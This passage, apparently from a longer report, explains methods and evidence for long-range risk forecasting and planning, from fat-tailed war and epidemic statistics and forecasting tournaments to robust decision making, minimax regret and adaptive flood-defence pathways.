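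The statistical evidence is less settled for epidemics than for wars. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and concludes that a power law is possible but that other distributions could explain the data equally well. A lognormal distribution, for example, can also produce enormous extremes, but its average is always finite, while a power law's can be infinite. Seventy-two events, most of them poorly counted, are too few to determine the shape of the tail. The disagreement matters less for planning than it seems to, because either shape allows an epidemic far worse than any in living memory, and Cirillo and Taleb's point about multiplication depends on how infection works rather than on which curve fits best.

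### Whether it happens and how bad it is

Taleb, a critic of forecasting, and Tetlock, a leading forecasting researcher, distinguished two kinds of bet in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A binary has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a war will break out by December. A "vanilla" exposure varies with the size of the outcome, as a hospital's workload varies with the number of wounded. They argued that most real exposures are vanilla, and that black swans and model errors affect these much more than they affect binaries.

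Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the mathematics. Let P_K be the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold K. A forecaster who multiplies P_K by K gets only part of the expected loss from events above the threshold. The full amount is

G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The added term accounts for how far losses may exceed the threshold. For a power law, it equals K·P_K divided by (α − 1). The term is half the forecaster's figure at α = 3 and ten times that figure at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, it is infinite unless something caps the loss.

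Errors in the probability of a war grow in the same way when they are converted into errors in its size. To find the size of war that has a given probability, one raises the probability to the power −1/α. If α is 0.65 and the probability is wrong by a factor of two, the size will be wrong by a factor of almost three. Taleb and colleagues add that the probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions, since wars could become rarer but so much deadlier that the expected toll rises. An excellent record of predicting whether wars will occur would not reveal this rise.

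Tetlock had meanwhile built a research programme on yes-or-no questions. His teams found, trained and pooled unusually accurate forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, and won tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Cirillo called the use of such tournaments for extreme risks a "masquerade". In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were never meant to estimate tails. The organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes, so that forecasters could learn from feedback.

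Their main argument is that better forecasting and concern about catastrophe are complementary. Any alarm system has to trade missed disasters against false alarms. In their illustrative figures, roughly based on tournament results, ordinary forecasters who catch 50% of events also raise an alarm in 31% of the cases where nothing happens. Superforecasters who catch the same 50% raise false alarms in only 16% of those cases. Forecasting skill improves this trade-off, and somebody else, such as a minister, can still decide to accept many false alarms because a missed disaster would be terrible.

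Tetlock and colleagues also question whether anyone can do without probabilities. If planners had to act on every story of systemic disaster, anyone who could invent a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Someone has to judge which stories are too far-fetched, and that means estimating probability, even if nobody writes down a number. In their example, intelligence officers tell a US president in the autumn of 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 has risen from 1% to 10%. The president would be more likely to act if he knew how accurate those officers had been in the past.

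Taleb and colleagues deny that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary, and say it meant the opposite. They doubt that any commander would act differently if the estimated risk of conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. They argue that "warning is not predicting", and that decisions about pandemics should rest on the whole distribution of possible losses, especially its tail.

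Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy needs P_K, but one deciding how many hospital beds to build needs the distribution of casualties, which a good estimate of P_K will not supply. The two measures differ less at the very top of the scale, because human extinction either happens or does not, and no larger death toll is possible. Its probability is therefore what a planner would want to know, but nobody can check an estimate of it against a track record. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their training may shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be for this to happen.

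### When the risk estimate is wrong

For some dangers there is no record at all, and experts calculate the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

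Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times what the engineers reported. Halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve that total, while refining the calculation until the reported risk is one in a trillion would barely change it.

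Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case because some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^−40. No human reasoning is that reliable. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an error in the argument would be 10^31 times as large as that figure.

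This does not show that the collider was dangerous. A flaw in the safety argument would not make the world likely to end, and the formula does not help estimate P(X|not A), the risk in that case. The example above uses a guess of 1 in 1,000. Someone could make almost any activity look reckless by raising that guess, or make the problem disappear by lowering it. The formula is mainly useful for showing where further effort should go. If a second, independent argument also limits the risk to one in a billion, and also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk then falls to about two in a billion, provided that the two arguments do not share a hidden mistake.

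Long-horizon plans are especially vulnerable to errors in estimating rare events, because an argument that is sound today may rest on a fact that will change within twenty years. A calculation of how rarely a power grid will fail may be correct for a grid run by human operators but wrong for the grid that replaces it.

### Extremes that give warning

The physicist Didier Sornette disputes a different part of Taleb's case, the claim that the largest events come from the same process as smaller ones and so can't be distinguished in advance. Sornette argues that some of the largest events are "dragon kings", which are even larger than the power law would suggest because a special mechanism, such as self-reinforcing feedback, produces them. This mechanism can leave traces before the event. For example, a pressure tank that is close to bursting gives off faint cracking sounds at an accelerating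 rate. Sornette thinks that some financial bubbles behave similarly, with prices rising at an ever-increasing rate until the market crashes.

Engineers can test the claim about tanks by bursting more of them. Similar claims about markets are harder to test, because a crash can't be repeated and an analyst who issues enough warnings will eventually be right. Clauset's data on wars are evidence against such a claim, because the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, fits the same power law as much smaller wars. Its size therefore gives no reason to suppose that it had a special cause. It may still have had visible precursors, as many historians would insist, but crises that ended peacefully had them too.

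Even where Sornette is right, the warning signs appear when a system is already under strain, and someone has to be watching the right measurements to see them. Two months' warning is enough for a bank to sell its holdings before a crash, but not for a health ministry to train the nurses it would need in a pandemic.

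## The case for forecasting twenty years ahead, and its track record

Meliorists accept that predictions get worse over longer horizons, but they think how quickly depends on the subject. Small disturbances ruin a weather forecast within weeks, whereas astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead. Most of what a safety planner needs to know lies in between. Nobody can say who will be president of the United States in 25 years, but it is easy to predict that Iceland will probably still have no nuclear weapons. The meliorist case depends on finding harder questions than the one about Iceland that people can still answer well.

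Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), compare a good long-range forecaster to an engineer who inspects houses on a hillside. The engineer cannot say when a house will slide down, but can estimate how the risk changes with the slope, soil, foundation depth and storm severity. They suggest that political experts could do something similar for "slow-motion variables", such as national borders and the list of nuclear-armed states, which change rarely and for reasons that people partly understand.

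The meliorists' opponents, the radical skeptics, think that small accidents can change a society's course so much that any success in long-range forecasting must be luck. Both positions are hard to refute, because a meliorist can blame a failure on the choice of subject and a skeptic can dismiss a success as a fluke. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want both sides, before the next study, to bet on how large the experts' advantage will be and to say how much each possible result would change their minds.

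### Adding up a yearly risk

A planner usually needs the probability of a disaster over the whole life of a plan, but experts and historical records often supply a yearly figure. If the yearly probability is f, the chance of at least one disaster in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

The formula starts with the chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk is 1% a year, a country gets through one year with probability 0.99, two years with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and twenty years with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. That leaves an 18% chance of disaster within twenty years. Over a century, the chance is 63%.

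People who don't know the formula tend to take shortcuts. Some add up the yearly figures, which is nearly right over twenty years (20% instead of 18%) but gives a 100% chance of disaster over a century. Others use the yearly figure for the whole period. According to Tetlock and colleagues, many experiments have found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates, so a planner should expect advisers to underestimate it too.

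The formula assumes that f stays the same and that the years are independent, so a year without an accident is no evidence about the next one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new type of reactor has a design flaw, and that the reactor has a 10% chance of an accident each year if it has the flaw and no chance otherwise. The risk in the first year is 1%, as before, but the risk over twenty years is only 9%, because there is a 90% chance that the reactor was never dangerous. Each year without an accident is also evidence that the design is sound.

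Assuming a constant yearly rate understates a risk that is rising. If a danger starts at 1% a year and doubles every five years, as it might while a hazardous technique spreads, the chance of at least one disaster in twenty years is 54%. For a young technology, the constant rate is therefore the first assumption to check.

Any error in f also carries through to the result. A yearly risk of 0.5% comes to 10% over twenty years, and one of 2% comes to 33%. Few advisers could use experience to distinguish those two yearly risks, because most twenty-year periods would contain no disaster at either rate.

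### Extending a trend with an error band

Planners who depend on the price or performance of a technology can often extend its past trend. The obvious objection is that trends stop, as Masrani said of Moore's law. To measure how much this matters, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer. They made simple extrapolations from various past dates, using only the data available at each date, and checked how far the forecasts missed.

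Their model works with y, the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year y changes by a constant drift μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

The standard deviation of the shocks is K. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead.

The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, because a bad year raises the starting point for every later year, and the variance from this source grows in proportion to τ. The forecaster will also have estimated the drift slightly wrongly and will repeat that mistake for every year of the forecast, so the variance from this source grows with τ². Together they give

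variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Forecasters also have to estimate K. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and use Student's t distribution, which gives a somewhat wider band than a normal distribution would.

A technology with a drift of −0.10 gets about 10% cheaper each year, as solar modules have since 1980. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also vary more from year to year, and a K of about 0.10 is typical at this speed. With twenty years of data and a twenty-year horizon, the bracket is 20 + 400/20 = 40. The variance is then 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and the standard deviation is 0.63.

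If the technology costs $100 today, the central forecast for twenty years ahead is $13.50, with a 95% band from $3.60 to $51. That band is too wide for a manufacturer setting a price, but a planner may only need to know that the technology will very probably cost about half as much as now, or less.

With five years of data instead of twenty, the bracket rises to 100 and the band runs from less than $1 to $217, so the forecaster could not even be confident that the price would fall. Shocks in neighbouring years also tend to be similar, and a moderate amount of this (θ = 0.5 in Farmer and Lafond's notation) widens the original band, which then runs from $2.40 to $78.

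In the tests on past data, the errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicts, once the model allowed for this resemblance between neighbouring years. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Farmer and Lafond also found little sign of fat tails in the errors, so technology costs seem much less prone to extreme surprises than deaths in wars.

There are reasons to be more cautious than these results suggest. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. For decades, experts in the United States underestimated its cost by a factor of about three. A forecaster at the start of the record would not have known which technologies to drop. Many of the series are also only 15 or 20 years long, so few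 can test a twenty-year forecast.

Forecasters can extrapolate a technology's cost from the date or, using Wright's law, from the total amount produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of the two methods and found that, in the vast majority of cases, they missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A planner who gets the same answer from both therefore learns little more than he would from using one.

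The cost of DNA sequencing, a fast-moving technology that matters to anyone planning against engineered diseases, had a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83 in Farmer and Lafond's data. Based on twelve yearly changes, the 20-year forecast band runs from about 30 times cheaper to more than ten trillion times cheaper. That range is too wide for planning a budget, but it does support the statement that sequencing will become much cheaper.

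The method also needs past data to extrapolate from, and CRISPR gene editing had none in 2006. Even when a curve exists, it shows what a technology will cost but not how people will use it, which is often what matters for safety.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Neither method helps much with a question such as whether Iran will build a nuclear weapon, which calls for judgement about a particular country. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead. But he had asked experts some longer-range questions as a sideline to his main research, and the deadline for the last of the 25-year questions passed in 2022.

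Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988, and another 34 in 1997, about the spread of nuclear weapons. Each group considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if the topic was central to their work. The 1988 group had four experts on nuclear proliferation, and the 1997 group had eleven on proliferation and nine on borders.

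The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Low scores are easy to get when events are rare. Someone who answers 0% every time scores 0 on each country that does not change and 1 on each that does, so their average score equals the proportion that changed. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so five of the 42 answers over 25 years were "yes", and always answering 0% would have scored 0.12. Experts need to beat that figure, not just 0.25.

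| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Across all three periods, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that did not. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When the experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

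Expertise on borders gave no such advantage, and forecasting error grew 2.5 times faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons. Both groups still did better than a forecaster who always predicted no change, and even better than one who knew in advance what proportion of borders would change and gave that figure every time.

The difference between the subjects makes sense, because a country that wants a bomb needs years of engineering work, and outsiders can often see some of it. In 1997, one expert wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. All three forecasts came true. Nobody understands the causes of secession nearly as well, and a provincial crisis can change a border without a decade of visible work beforehand.

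Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in their own evidence. The groups were small, and participants had only about a minute for each country. They had to answer in multiples of 10% and were told to round down to zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also concede that conditions favored the forecasters, because the topics had been chosen to give them a fair chance and the period turned out to be placid.

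The small number of events is a further problem. All five "yes" answers come from three countries, and Pakistan's tests followed India's almost at once. The statistical tests count each country's 5-, 10- and 25-year results separately, although someone who gave Pakistan a high probability over ten years had to give it at least as high a probability over 25. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the result depended on accidents of history. When they rescored the answers as if Iran had acquired a weapon, the experts' advantage grew slightly. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having acquired weapons, the advantage shrank a little but did not disappear.

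The study therefore gives the meliorists real but limited support. It is good evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast anything political 25 years ahead, but weak evidence about how many other subjects resemble nuclear proliferation, because its questions were not a random sample of everything a planner might want to know.

In the table, the proliferation experts did no better at five years than a rule of always predicting no change, and they beat that rule only at 10 and 25 years. Their forecasts became less accurate with time, but the rule's accuracy fell faster because more countries had time to change. A long-range forecast can therefore be less reliable than a short-range one and still be more useful to a planner.

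### Forecasting a war that did not happen

Tetlock also asked the 1997 group for the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts on proliferation gave an average of 5% over 10 years, 11% over 25, 29% over 50 and 40% over a century. Applying the cumulative formula to their 5% gives 12%, 23% and 40% for the later periods, so their answers were fairly consistent. The non-experts gave 13% over 10 years, which implies 75% over a century, but their average for the century was only 42%. Part of this gap arises because an average hides disagreement between individuals, but the gap also fits the tendency to underestimate how risk accumulates.

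No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better than the non-experts. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73, where lower is better. We cannot tell from a single run of history whether the experts judged the danger correctly or were lucky. Tetlock and colleagues say the true yearly risk could have been 5%, or a billion times smaller.

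They therefore recommend a different score for catastrophes. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives probability f to an event that happens receives a penalty of −ln(f). The penalty is 2.3 for a forecast of 10% and twice that, 4.6, for a forecast of 1%. The corresponding Brier scores are much closer together, at 0.81 and 0.98. The logarithmic rule therefore gives a forecaster with a reputation to protect more reason to take small probabilities seriously. The rule still cannot correct a forecast of an event that has not happened yet, and it scores only whether a catastrophe occurs, so it does not answer Taleb's question about how large the catastrophe would be.

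### Why published success rates run from 14% to 76%

Kott and Perconti review several earlier studies of technology forecasts alongside their own results for military technology. The success rates differ so widely that they can support almost any opinion about whether such forecasts work.

| Study | What it scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues (2013) | Technology forecasts that named a year | The event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon, before or after the named year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
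| Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) | 18 scenarios for mental health care, 30 years ahead | The scenario did or did not occur, as predicted | 13 of 18, or 72% |
| Albright (2002) | Forecasts from 1967 for the year 2000 | Judges considered the forecast correct | About 80% for computers and communication, below 50% elsewhere |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts from the 1990s for military technology in 2020 | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

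Different scoring rules explain part of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose a forecast made in 1996 said that a certain weapon would exist in 2020. Because the horizon is 24 years, Fye and colleagues would have counted the forecast as a success if the weapon appeared within about seven years of 2020. Kott and Perconti would have accepted any date up to 2020. If the weapon appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail under Fye and colleagues' rule but succeed under Kott and Perconti's. The results would be reversed if it appeared in 2024, but Kott and Perconti's rule is more lenient overall because it tests whether a technology exists by the forecast date, not when it arrived.

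Kott and Perconti also used a fairly lenient test of whether a technology existed. The technology needed only a tested and qualified prototype, a commercial offer or an experimental deployment in any technologically developed country. They chose this rule because armies often leave new equipment unused until a war makes it necessary. The rule is a sensible way to judge whether researchers chose promising topics, but a defence ministry that wants to know what an enemy will have in large numbers needs a stricter one.

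Removing the authors' hedges, on the other hand, worked against the forecasters. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army then rated the statements. Each statement received between four and ten ratings, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by favouring the majority and the most knowledgeable raters. The list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. They could not both be right, but one of them very likely was, so a perfect score on that pair was impossible and a terrible one was unlikely.

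Forecast accuracy varied by subject even within a single study, which differences in scoring rules cannot explain. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts scored an average of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. Forecasts about sensors and intelligence gathering scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright had found a similar pattern in the forecasts from 1967, where most of those outside computing were wrong. He attributed the better results in computing and communication to long, steady trends that a forecaster could already extend.

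The cost model makes this explanation more plausible. The more steeply a price falls, the wider the error band around its trend, but the whole band may still lie far below today's price. A forecaster can then have little idea how cheap computing will be in twenty years and still safely predict a device that needs a hundred times more computing for the same money. Forecasts of new engines or armour rarely have such a wide margin for error.

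These figures exclude technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study, because a country can suffer as much from a weapon it did not foresee as from one it wrongly expected.

### Why the older record settles so little

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), hoped to learn from old forecasts how far to trust new ones. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he examined the studies by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues, Albright, and Parente. He also commissioned a follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

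Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast must be. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet had thousands of users long before it had billions, so the decade in which that forecast came true depends on what "wide" means.

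People can disagree about how accurate even a precise forecast was. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 369. The forecast missed the level by only 3%, but because the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, it overestimated the increase by roughly a quarter. The error in the increase is the better test of whether the forecasters understood emissions, although the error in the level makes them look more accurate.

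Old forecasts also rarely include numerical probabilities. If half of a person's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one if they gave each 90%. The words forecasters used instead, such as "possibly" and "likely", mean very different things to different readers.

The most serious problem may be what Muehlhauser calls the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can build up an impressive record by choosing easy questions, so we need to know how well a simple method would have done on the same ones. In the study of mental health care, someone who tossed a coin for each of the 18 scenarios would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters, who got 13 right, probably did better than chance. But an ordinary nurse in 1981 might also have got 13 right, and nobody tested that. Kott and Perconti's 76% has no baseline.

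Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since few organisers planned to check the results. When one method did better than another, the studies could seldom show why. Past exercises may also differ from current planning, because forecasters can now train with feedback and start from base rates. Muehlhauser did not conclude that long-range forecasting fails, and he later pressed Tetlock to publish the 25-year results. The sceptic's 14% and the meliorist's 76% come from evidence with much the same faults.

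### The first results of the 2022 risk tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided many of these faults. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. They gave numerical forecasts on 172 questions about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded accuracy and good arguments, and recruited educated members of the public for comparison.

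By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
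|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so these failures are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones. The mistake still matters because the forecasters made it only three years ahead, on a subject that the tournament had singled out as a possible threat to humanity.

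Both groups were instead too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists 0.60 million, about 60 times the actual amount. Planners therefore cannot correct forecasts by assuming that forecasters are always too optimistic about new technology, or always too cautious.

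The results support the meliorists' claim that predictability depends on the subject. In the earlier study, proliferation experts assigned an average probability of 72% to nuclear tests that took place up to 25 years later. Here, experienced forecasters assigned 9.7% to AI results that came within three years. The comparison is rough because the questions took different forms, but it suggests that predictability can depend more on the subject than on the length of the forecast, and that AI may be hard to forecast even over short periods.

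The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than the public. But individually they failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Three years may also have been too short for the forecasters' knowledge to make a difference, just as five years had been too short for the proliferation experts to improve on a prediction of no change.

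The median of the participants' answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the extended trend. Tetlock and colleagues had also found that combining answers improved accuracy, with the largest gain at 25 years. A planner with the budget for only one expert opinion would therefore do well to collect several cheaper ones and compare them with the trend. Combining opinions removes random mistakes, but not an error that everyone shares, such as the one about AI.

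The organisers had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range judgement to trust. Participants disagreed about the chance of human extinction or other disasters by 2100, and planners can't wait until then to learn who was right. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on any of the long-range risks, so it gave planners little reason to favour one view over another.

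This leaves open whether a good record over three years predicts good judgement over twenty. The superforecasters and the specialists had nearly equal records, so a government cannot use those records to choose between their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030, eight years after the tournament. The results will show whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, and whether those who were differ from the other forecasters in their views about the end of the century.

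## Planning for many futures instead of one forecast

A government that cannot tell which forecasters to believe can still compare its plans by asking in which futures each one would fail. It can then look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably across many futures even if it is the best in none. In 2003 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, turned this idea into a method for long-term policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed that planners stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests. (This Popper is Steven, not the philosopher Karl.)

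Analysts commonly make the best forecast they can and then recommend the plan that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this often ends badly under deep uncertainty. People either argue about the forecast and never get to the plans, or accept the forecast and choose a plan that fails when the forecast turns out wrong. Lempert and colleagues' method, Robust Decision Making, instead starts with a plan and searches for the conditions under which it would fail.

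### A water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and left out climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test that plan.

The analysis began with a list of goals, options, uncertainties and models. The main goal was to keep the total cost, including the cost of any shortages, less than 20% above the original estimate. The options included recycling more wastewater, storing surplus water for dry years and helping customers use less. The uncertainties included the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its own targets. A computer model then calculated what a plan would cost under any set of assumptions.

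RAND tested the 2005 plan against 200 such sets, each describing a possible future up to 2030. Nobody had to say which was most likely. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of them.

The next step was to find out what the failures had in common, so that the managers would know what to guard against. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: at least 10% less rain, a drop of at least 3% in the rainwater that seeps into underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected.

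They could then change the plan and test it again. One version kept all the early steps of the 2005 plan but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand had grown beyond a set size, the agency would take corrective action. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and dry-year storage from the start cut them to 25, and the agency chose that version. A plan with every available improvement would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

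Lempert and colleagues report that the agency won support for the plan even from people who doubted climate change. That is plausible, since nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see where the old plan was weak. The drop from 60% to 12.5% is in the share of the 200 futures in which the plan failed. It can't be read as a drop in the probability of failure, because nobody had estimated how likely each future was. Most of the improvement also came from a promise to act later, which the computer model assumed managers would always keep.

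### Minimax regret with three plans and three futures

Another way to compare plans without probabilities is to calculate the regret of each one. This is the extra cost of having chosen that plan, once the future is known, instead of the best plan for that future:

regret = cost of the chosen plan − cost of the best plan in the same future

The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

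Suppose a health ministry is choosing a plan for epidemics up to 2046. It can do the minimum, stockpile drugs and vaccines against influenza, or build factories that can switch from one vaccine to another. These invented figures give the total cost of each plan in billions of pounds, including the damage from any epidemic.

| Cost (£bn) | No serious epidemic | Influenza pandemic | Pandemic of an unfamiliar virus |
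|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 60 | 90 |
| Influenza stockpile | 5 | 20 | 85 |
| Flexible factories | 12 | 35 | 40 |

Subtracting the lowest cost in each column from the others gives the regrets.

| Regret (£bn) | No serious epidemic | Influenza pandemic | Pandemic of an unfamiliar virus | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Influenza stockpile | 4 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
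| Flexible factories | 11 | 15 | 0 | **15** |

If the ministry's experts forecast an influenza pandemic, the stockpile is the best plan. The minimax-regret rule selects the factories instead, because the ministry's regret from choosing them would be at most £15 billion, whereas its regret from choosing the stockpile would be £45 billion if the virus turned out to be unfamiliar.

The ministry can also work out how unlikely an unfamiliar virus would have to be for the stockpile to cost less on average. Compared with the stockpile, the factories save £45 billion if an unfamiliar virus arrives, but cost £7 billion more if there is no serious epidemic and £15 billion more if there is an influenza pandemic. Let p be the probability of the unfamiliar virus. If the only alternative is no serious epidemic, the two plans cost the same on average when 45p = 7(1 − p), so the stockpile is cheaper if p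 is below about 13%. If the only alternative is an influenza pandemic, they cost the same when 45p = 15(1 − p), so the stockpile is cheaper if p is below 25%.

Above 25%, the factories therefore have the lowest average cost of the three plans, no matter how the remaining probability is divided. Below 13%, the stockpile always has a lower average cost than the factories. Two experts who estimate 30% and 60% would both build the factories, even though they disagree a great deal about the future. If their estimates are 5% and 30%, they have to settle their disagreement, or at least decide which mistake would be worse.

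The minimax-regret rule ignores probabilities, so it would select the factories even if everyone agreed that an unfamiliar virus had only a 1% chance of arriving. It is therefore a poor rule when people have good evidence about probabilities. Robust Decision Making does not depend on this rule, and the water agency used a limit on costs instead.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

The water agency's five-yearly check is a simple form of adaptive planning, in which planners decide in advance which signals will lead to which changes. The Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a fuller version in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013).

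Their planners identify the conditions under which each measure would no longer be enough, which they call its tipping point. A sea wall that can cope with a rise of 60 centimetres has its tipping point there, whether the sea reaches that level in 2060 or 2110. The planners then work out which measures could follow the wall, and which of them an early choice would rule out. They draw the result like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where the city could change from one to another.

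To know when to change, the planners need a signpost, which is something they monitor, and a trigger, which is the value at which they start on the next measure. The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to build:

trigger = tipping point − (rate of change × time needed to act)

If the sea is rising by 6 millimetres a year and a higher wall takes 15 years to build, the sea will rise 9 centimetres during construction. For the wall to be ready when the rise reaches 60 centimetres, work must start at 51. But if the sea then starts rising by 12 millimetres a year, the rise will reach 60 centimetres after only seven and a half years, when the new wall is half finished. The planners need to monitor the rate as well as the level, and to leave a margin in case the rate changes.

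### London's flood defences

The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, which the Environment Agency, England's flood authority, began carrying out in 2012. It covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, along with the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London. The walls upstream of the gates keep out ordinary high tides, and operators close the gates when they expect the water to rise over the walls.

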